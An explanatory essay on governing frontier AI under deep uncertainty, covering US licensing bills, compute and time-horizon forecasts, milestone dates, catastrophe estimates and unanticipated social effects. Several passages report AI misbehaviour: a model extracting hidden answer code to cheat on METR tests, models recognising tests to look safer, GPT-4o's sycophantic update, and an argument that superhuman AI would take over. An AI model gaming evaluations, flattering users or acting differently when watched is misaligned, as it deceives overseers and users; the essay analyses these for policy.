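# Governing advanced AI under deep uncertainty: forecasts, public fears and the speed of institutions

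## What deep uncertainty means and why it applies to advanced AI

Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable those outcomes are. Much of the research on it comes from water management and adaptation to climate change, where a reservoir may have to serve a city for decades in a climate that nobody can predict in detail. Governments face similar uncertainty about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most acutely about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

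The United States Congress faced a decision of this kind in December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and compares it with the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act, however, contains no binding federal safety standards, while under the SAFE AI Act government evaluators would work inside the companies.

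Other politicians wanted much more regulation than a licence, or much less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks), with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned Congress not to smother American innovation, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

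A senator voting on licensing needs to know how capable the models will be by the time the licensing office opens, whether its tests would catch a dangerous one, and whether developers would comply or move abroad. Experts disagree on the answers. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Russell and Narayanan were both senior advisers to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, so the senator cannot resolve the disagreement by finding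 better-qualified advisers.

### Risk, uncertainty, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. Each row is an act the decision-maker could choose, each column is a state of the world she does not control, and each cell is the consequence of that act in that state (Helgeson 2018, *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*). At a roulette table, the rows are the possible bets and the columns are the slots where the ball can land. If she can give each state j a probability p(j) and each consequence a number u(a, j) for how good it is, she can calculate the expected utility of each act a, which is the sum of p(j) × u(a, j) over all states, and choose the act with the highest total. The terms below differ in how much of this table the decision-maker can fill in.

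**Risk** is the case in which the whole table is full, including the probabilities. Some uses of AI come close. Suppose a firm uses a model to read 10,000 invoices a month, and long experience with the same model and the same kind of invoice shows that it misreads 2 in 100. If each mistake costs $30 to correct, the firm can expect 200 mistakes and a bill of $6,000 a month, which it can compare with the cost of a clerk. Real Russian roulette is also a case of risk, because the player knows that one chamber in six is loaded. Nobody has comparable odds for superintelligence. AP quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes very badly. His estimate is a personal judgement, with no record of earlier cases behind it.

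**Knightian uncertainty** is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under this kind of uncertainty, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes but has no agreed probabilities for them. The course of AI progress to 2030 is an example. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible: progress slows or levels off, perhaps because data or energy runs short; it continues at its recent rate; or it accelerates dramatically, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research itself.

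Some decision theorists, in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, doubt that deep uncertainty is a separate category. They argue that anyone who has to choose can be pressed to state the odds at which she would bet, and that those odds are her probabilities. That may be right for one person, but a legislature has hundreds of members, each with their own odds, and averaging them would hide the disagreement the legislature has to settle.

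Under **deep uncertainty**, the contents of the cells are also in dispute. Helgeson, drawing on work by the policy analyst Robert Lempert and colleagues, lists what decision-makers may not know or agree on: the probabilities, the actions open to them now and later, the outcomes of those actions, and the value of those outcomes. The licensing bill is a fairly good example. One senator supposes that tests before release would stop a dangerous model. Another doubts it, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. A third expects licensing mainly to protect the large companies that can afford the paperwork. These senators would disagree about what the policy would do even if they all knew how fast AI was going to advance. They also differ in how they weigh lost innovation against a small chance of disaster.

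The words "do not agree" in the definition are open to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a policy can create disagreement by dissenting loudly, so it matters who disagrees and over what. Disagreement between two senior advisers to the same scientific review, who both know the evidence, is a much better sign of deep uncertainty than a president calling the danger a hoax, which is not enough by itself.

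**Ignorance**, as Andrew Stirling, a scholar of science policy at the University of Sussex, uses the word, means that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete and nobody knows what is missing. Nobody can give a current example, because naming a missing outcome would add it to the list, but we can identify where such ignorance would do damage. In October 2026 Anthropic was pitching a draft bill to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, the draft would let the government block a model only for a risk arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's evasion of its developer's control. With such a list, companies know where they stand, but the government would have no power under the draft to block a model over a kind of danger that nobody had thought of when it was written.

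### Control, speed and proof

The best-known account of why governments struggle with new technology is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once it is in wide use, they can see the effects, but firms, workers and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and arrangements that people can correct cheaply, and learning by small steps.

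Frontier AI doesn't quite fit Collingridge's scheme, in which society gains knowledge of a technology as it loses control over it. With AI, society may lose much of its control before it gains that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet developers replace the underlying models so often that there is little time to learn their effects.

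The pacing problem, as Larry Downes described it in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), is that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the bill's biggest problem. Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents can reliably complete grew in about a year from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. If that rate continued, the tasks would be about five times as long when the measures took effect as when the bill passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, raised a similar concern about a federal proposal to keep states from passing certain AI laws for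 three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Bengio and colleagues give the standard statement of the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They have to choose a standard of proof, and the American bills differ widely on this. CNA reports that under the draft Anthropic pitched, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a federal judge would decide. Under Schiff's licensing bill, the developer has to win approval first.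 Given the same thin evidence, a model would be released under Anthropic's draft but probably not under Schiff's bill.

These three ideas are worth keeping apart, though writers often conflate them. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, for example, has called the Collingridge dilemma simply a restatement of the pacing problem. If Congress could pass and enforce a good law overnight, the pacing problem would disappear. The Collingridge dilemma would remain, because Congress would still have to act either before anyone understood the technology or after society depended on it. If Congress instead had perfect foresight but moved as slowly as it does now, its members would know precisely which law they needed and still pass it two years late. Even with faster lawmaking or better but imperfect foresight, legislators would still have to decide how sure they must be before restricting a company. That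 decision depends on values as much as facts, because it depends on which mistake they would rather make.

### Why more research does not simply remove the uncertainty

Funding more research helps. It can turn ignorance into uncertainty by identifying an outcome that nobody had listed, and for narrow questions it can turn uncertainty into risk, as in the invoice example. But there are three obstacles that more funding alone does not remove.

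The technology changes while people study it. A team that spends a year measuring how a model affects programmers' work will publish its results after those programmers have moved to a different model. Even a single model's abilities are not fixed, because many recent gains come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power on each answer.

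People also adapt, both to the technology and to what others find out about it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no such attack follows, an observer cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. Criminals learn which tricks get past the safeguards, so a measured rate of misuse goes out of date. Models also now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This widens the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests before release show and how a system behaves in use.

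Some evidence appears only after wide use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous failure. If the true chance of failure per run is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds roughly 3 in 10,000. A clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 210,000 failures a week if 700 million people each used the system once a week. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Effects on wages, schooling or friendship are even harder to detect in advance, because they depend on how large numbers of people respond to one another, which laboratory tests can't reproduce.

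### Those who do not think the uncertainty is deep

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-developed case that the future of AI is less uncertain than this. They argue that a new ability in a laboratory has little effect until someone builds a useful product on it and organisations rearrange their work around the product, and that these later steps happen only as fast as people can carry them out. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. If AI follows the same course, earlier technologies are a fair guide to it, and regulators will have time to see its effects and correct their policies. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim certainty, and they recommend policies that build resilience whichever view turns out to be right. The record so far is mixed. People have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably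 fewer than 10% use it, and the number of users shows little about how much work has changed. A harder problem for the argument is that some harms can occur before AI is widely adopted. The swarms of AI agents that hacked into public websites in 2026, which two senators cited in a letter that Solender describes, did not depend on any company reorganising its work.

On the opposite side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim to know the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot choose the goals that AI systems acquire in training, that almost any such goals would be better served without humans in the way, and that a system far more intelligent than people would prevail. They concede that they cannot foresee how it would win, just as a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but can be confident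 of losing to it. If they are right, the table's "build superhuman AI" row shows the same disaster in every column, and a legislator can reject it without any probabilities. However, the argument depends on each of its steps, and nobody has yet observed a superhuman system of the kind it describes. A senator who gives each of four independent steps a 90% probability arrives at about 66% for the conclusion. A defender can answer that several separate routes lead to the same disaster, so multiplying along one of them understates the danger. Many people would consider 66% ample reason to act, but the estimate is disputed, so the senator still has to compare the rows of a table that her colleagues would fill in differently.

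## How far AI capabilities can be forecast

Forecasters can help a legislator fill in such a table, but how much depends on what she asks them. They can tell her roughly how much computing power AI developers will have next year. They are less accurate about average test scores, and less accurate still about particular abilities and how a model will behave once the public has it. They are least accurate about dates, such as the year in which AI will be able to replace human researchers.

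### Computing power and spending

Computing power is the easiest of these to forecast because much of it is physical. A data centre takes a year or more to build, and its owner has to order chips and arrange electricity in advance, so analysts can count much of next year's capacity while it is still being built. Growth has also been fairly steady. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which means it doubled every five or six months.

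The trend in training compute can't continue forever, because each increase takes more money and electricity than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI to advance very fast, but even they think that growth in training compute will slow (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). A recession or an export ban could slow it sooner.

A correct forecast of computing power is also not enough to predict what developers will achieve with it. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Even a perfect forecast of Anthropic's training compute would therefore not have predicted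 the change. Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied to a single input, such as training scale, are likely to be incomplete.

### Aggregate test scores

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. A simple one is L = E + a × C^(−b), where L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the computing power, and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used this method to accurately predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. The formula does not show which exams a model with a given L will pass or which jobs it can do.

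Forecasters often track AI capabilities using averages over many tests, which are steadier than any single score. To check such trends, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A forecaster who had extended a straight line through the earlier scores on those three measures would have underestimated later progress, because those scores predated reasoning models.

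The acceleration at Anthropic that METR reported in November may be another such break. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought most of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

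This estimate should be treated with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also left out of the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI's figures show a smaller difference, with progress of 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

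Still, the finding surprised specialists. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. One reason was that the public could see only the models Anthropic had released. Adding its newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasts based on public models start from capabilities that are some months out of date.

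### METR's time horizon

Individual tests are poorly suited to tracking long-term trends because models soon score close to full marks, researchers replace the test with a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. Nobody can forecast a model's score in 2035 on a test that does not exist yet, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) points out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

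To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, which can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). The horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

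A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held up to 99% success, the horizon would be about seven seconds. This is only an illustration, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones. But a regulator who worries about one failure in a hundred should not use the 50% chart to measure reliability.

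The horizon has grown exponentially, and the usual summary of its growth is a doubling time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published several, in days:

| Models released since | Original set of tasks | Revised set, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Most of the gap between the doubling times of 196 and 89 days comes from the choice of starting year. Early models improved more slowly, so including them makes the trend line flatter. On the original tasks alone, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109. The rest of the gap comes from METR's revised task set, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, making the line steeper. But the doubling time measured from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its earlier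 estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

Both doubling times describe the past correctly but imply very different forecasts. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Starting from a model with a horizon of 16 hours, it would take about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. That is about 300 days at the faster rate and 665 at the slower one. Counted from 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the month-long horizon would arrive in March 2027 or March 2028. Both dates are earlier than the range METR projected in 2025, which ran from late 2028 to early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

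The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). But an error of that size in the starting level shifts the date when the horizon reaches a working month by only one or two months, while the choice of growth rate shifts it by a year.

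On 20 November 2026, METR published a new measurement that used longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The paper's title also includes the words "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, puts the new horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167, about a working month, requires 2.1 doublings, which at that rate would take until about July 2027. Faisal adds that the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer, so the figure covers the kind of work they do best.

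### Particular abilities

The average hides large differences between tasks. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours for software but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A government worried mainly about one ability, such as designing pathogens, learns little about it from an index dominated by programming.

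Trends in a single ability can also reverse. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on part of a programming test by extrapolating from models with a thousandth of its computing power. But the GPT-4 technical report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 did well. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

Forecasts of a particular test score also need careful grading. If the organisers add problems to the test after the forecast, the forecast and the result may cover different sets of problems, and this difference may explain part of an apparent miss.

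Specialists underestimated Anthropic's speed-up, but forecasters can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contained many numerical predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in February 2026 and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July they revised this to about 75%. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one separately, instead of by category, gave a median of 84% in the February data.

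### Behaviour in deployment

Forecasters extrapolate from pre-release tests to predict how a model will behave in use, but the evaluation gap, the difference between performance in tests and in use, makes these predictions less reliable. The gap exists partly because test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee's tasks depend on colleagues, half-remembered decisions and unwritten standards.

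OpenAI's data on its own staff illustrate the difference. Its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. There is indeed a large discrepancy between a benchmark horizon of a working week and a success rate below 50% on tasks of two to four hours.

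Naam is right about the level of the time horizon, but his case about its growth is weaker. Some of the discrepancy in level arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an experienced employee would finish it sooner. On growth, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by the autumn, a higher rate than they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. That suggests the horizon in actual use more than doubled in seven or eight months. Naam replies that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures can't settle the disagreement because, as the company warns, employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

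A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to it. The lower score alone would have badly understated what the model could be made to do. Evaluators have little time to find the best setup before release, whereas users will have months. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities and used five tasks. A low score on a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

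Models can also exploit the test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer than it is. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test environments often contain clues, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.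 Evaluators can make tests more like real use, look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, or keep monitoring it after release, but none of these is yet a full remedy.

### Dates of milestones

A forecast date for a milestone depends on guesses about both the speed of progress and how much progress the milestone requires, and the second guess is often shakier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster measured growth in AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Another was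 that a new model had impressed him, so he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

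The group revised its forecasts again after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, reports that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They calculated that the acceleration from AI was now five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, whereas in July measured progress had been behind it. The calculation uses METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the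 case for changing the date weaker. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A forecast date may also depend on a condition that gets lost when others repeat it. Suppose an expert assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, will arrive before 2100, and on that assumption gives 2045 as her median year. If she puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, her chance of AGI by 2045 is half of that, or 40%, so her unconditional median is later than 2045. A newspaper that printed the year without the condition would make her sound more confident than she is.

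Forecasts also depend on the exact wording of a milestone. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the milestone "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass several specified tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. The forecast date can slip because nobody has run the tests, even if AI progress has not slowed.

Two forecasters who name different years may have different milestones in mind, or only one of them may be assuming that nobody slows development. Some disagreement would remain even if all forecasters used the same definition, because they differ over whether AI research can speed itself up and how quickly other occupations would follow. None of them has a record of predicting these milestones, because none of the milestones has occurred.

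### Probabilities of catastrophe

The lack of a record is more serious for estimates of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of exchanging arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

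Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways of obtaining one. Insurers count past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third way is personal judgement, but a good record on elections or wars does not show that a forecaster can judge rare and unprecedented events. Her errors would also be hard to detect. If she put the risk at 1% and it was actually far lower, rejecting her figure at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 comparable independent questions without a single disaster, and nobody will ever have that many about human extinction.

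Defenders of the estimates reply that a government still makes an implicit judgment about the probability when it declines to state one. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a $10 billion safeguard would halve its chance. The safeguard's expected savings exceed its price if the disaster's probability is above 0.2%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the safeguard because nobody knows the probability is acting as if it were below 0.2%.

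The reply is sound, but it does not make anyone's estimate more accurate, and it applies equally to a government that imposes costly restrictions. It does suggest a better use for the estimates, which is to check whether disagreement about them changes the decision. An adviser who believes 0.38% and one who believes 3% would both buy the safeguard at $10 billion, so the government does not need to settle which is right. At $100 billion, the probability needed to justify the safeguard rises to 2%, the two advisers disagree, and the decision depends on a number that nobody can verify. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like the second, where a government needs another basis for its choice.

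### What a decision-maker may take from a forecast

She can plan on forecasts of computing power a year or two ahead, allowing for a shock. She can also use trends in test scores to get a range of dates, but only for tasks with checkable answers. Sometimes that range is enough to make a decision. For example, a law passed in December 2026 whose main provisions start 18 months later would take effect in June 2028, after every date calculated above for a month-long horizon (March 2027, July 2027 and March 2028). The law should therefore allow for models with that horizon, whichever of the growth rates is right.

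She should be stricter with milestone dates and ask exactly what the forecaster means by the milestone, what the date assumes about policy, and how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. She should not let a policy depend on the date. Xavier explains that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 have no probabilities attached because the evidence cannot rule out a plateau, continued progress or an acceleration. He recommends rules that would remain usable in all three cases. Mowshowitz is far more alarmed than Xavier but gives much the same advice. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he rejects plans that would take too long if the crucial events come as early as 2027, and plans that have no fallback if those events come later.

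## How to look for effects on society that nobody has listed

A legislator who reads a forecast that AI will handle month-long programming tasks by 2028 cannot tell from it what will happen to programmers, because that depends on how people use the technology.

A general-purpose technology has no fixed list of uses. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) point out in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* that people keep applying generative AI in new domains, which creates new risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law sorted systems by intended use and had no provisions for general-purpose models. Firms also adapt to the rules. Paz argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) that if a law puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, a developer may split a product into parts that each escape the label. Paz offers no data to support this, but the incentive is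 clear.

Effects also combine. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) gives the example of AI tools that raise productivity but may erode their users' skills over the years. A manager sees the gain within months but may discover the loss only when the tool fails and nobody remembers how to do the work. Testing the tool alone would not reveal this. Fourie cites Griffin and Jacobs, who reviewed just over 100 AI safety evaluations and concluded that no single one could reliably show a system's impact on society. For example, counting the false statements in a model's output does not show how many voters changed their minds because of them.

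### Merton's five sources of surprise

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of such surprises in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He listed five sources:

- People lack knowledge, sometimes because finding out would take more time than they can spare.
- They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- They want the immediate result so badly that they do not look beyond it. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
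- They act on a basic value without asking what will follow. Puritans worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, grew rich, and found it harder to stay frugal.
- They react to public predictions. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and his warnings helped workers to organise and so avoid that fate.

More research helps mainly when people overlook an effect because they lack knowledge or make a mistake. A company racing a rival has a strong immediate interest in releasing its model, and better studies will not help if its managers do not want to wait for them. Predictions about AI and jobs could also turn out wrong because people act on them. If enough students avoid programming because they have read that it has no future, employers may run short of programmers.

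Merton warned against treating "unanticipated" as another word for "undesirable". A government that searches only for harms will overlook benefits. Fourie complains that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for assessing the benefits to society alongside the risks.

### Unmeasured, overlooked and unimaginable effects

Experts sometimes foresee an effect that is still missing from a government's evidence because nobody has measured it. Emotional reliance on chatbots was one example. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* named it as a risk in August 2024, after testers had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and recommended further study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reported a four-week trial with 981 people. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but they had chosen how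 much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Governments had no figure for how common the problem was until October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of the 800 million it then counted, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment.

Experts could have caught other effects if anyone had looked. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version praised users' bad ideas and endorsed their anger. The flattery was so heavy that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Sharma and colleagues had already found this fault in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it. Yet the company admitted in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that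 none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. More than further research, OpenAI needed a checklist that included known faults and a rule that testers' unease could stop a release.

There are also effects that no one could have named in advance. Stirling calls this ignorance, and the only examples come from hindsight. For instance, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1928 because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Sydney Chapman explained how the ozone layer forms only in 1930, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed only in 1974 that these gases could destroy it. A safety panel in 1928 would have lacked the science to ask the right question. Even hindsight is unreliable, though, because after a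 surprise somebody can usually find an old remark that seems to predict it.

### Effects that stay in dispute after they arrive

Once people notice a change, they still have to work out what caused it, which Merton called the problem of causal imputation. The employment of young workers shows how hard that can be. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread loss of jobs in payroll records covering millions of American workers, but they did find a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, those with many tasks that AI can do or speed up, was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025.

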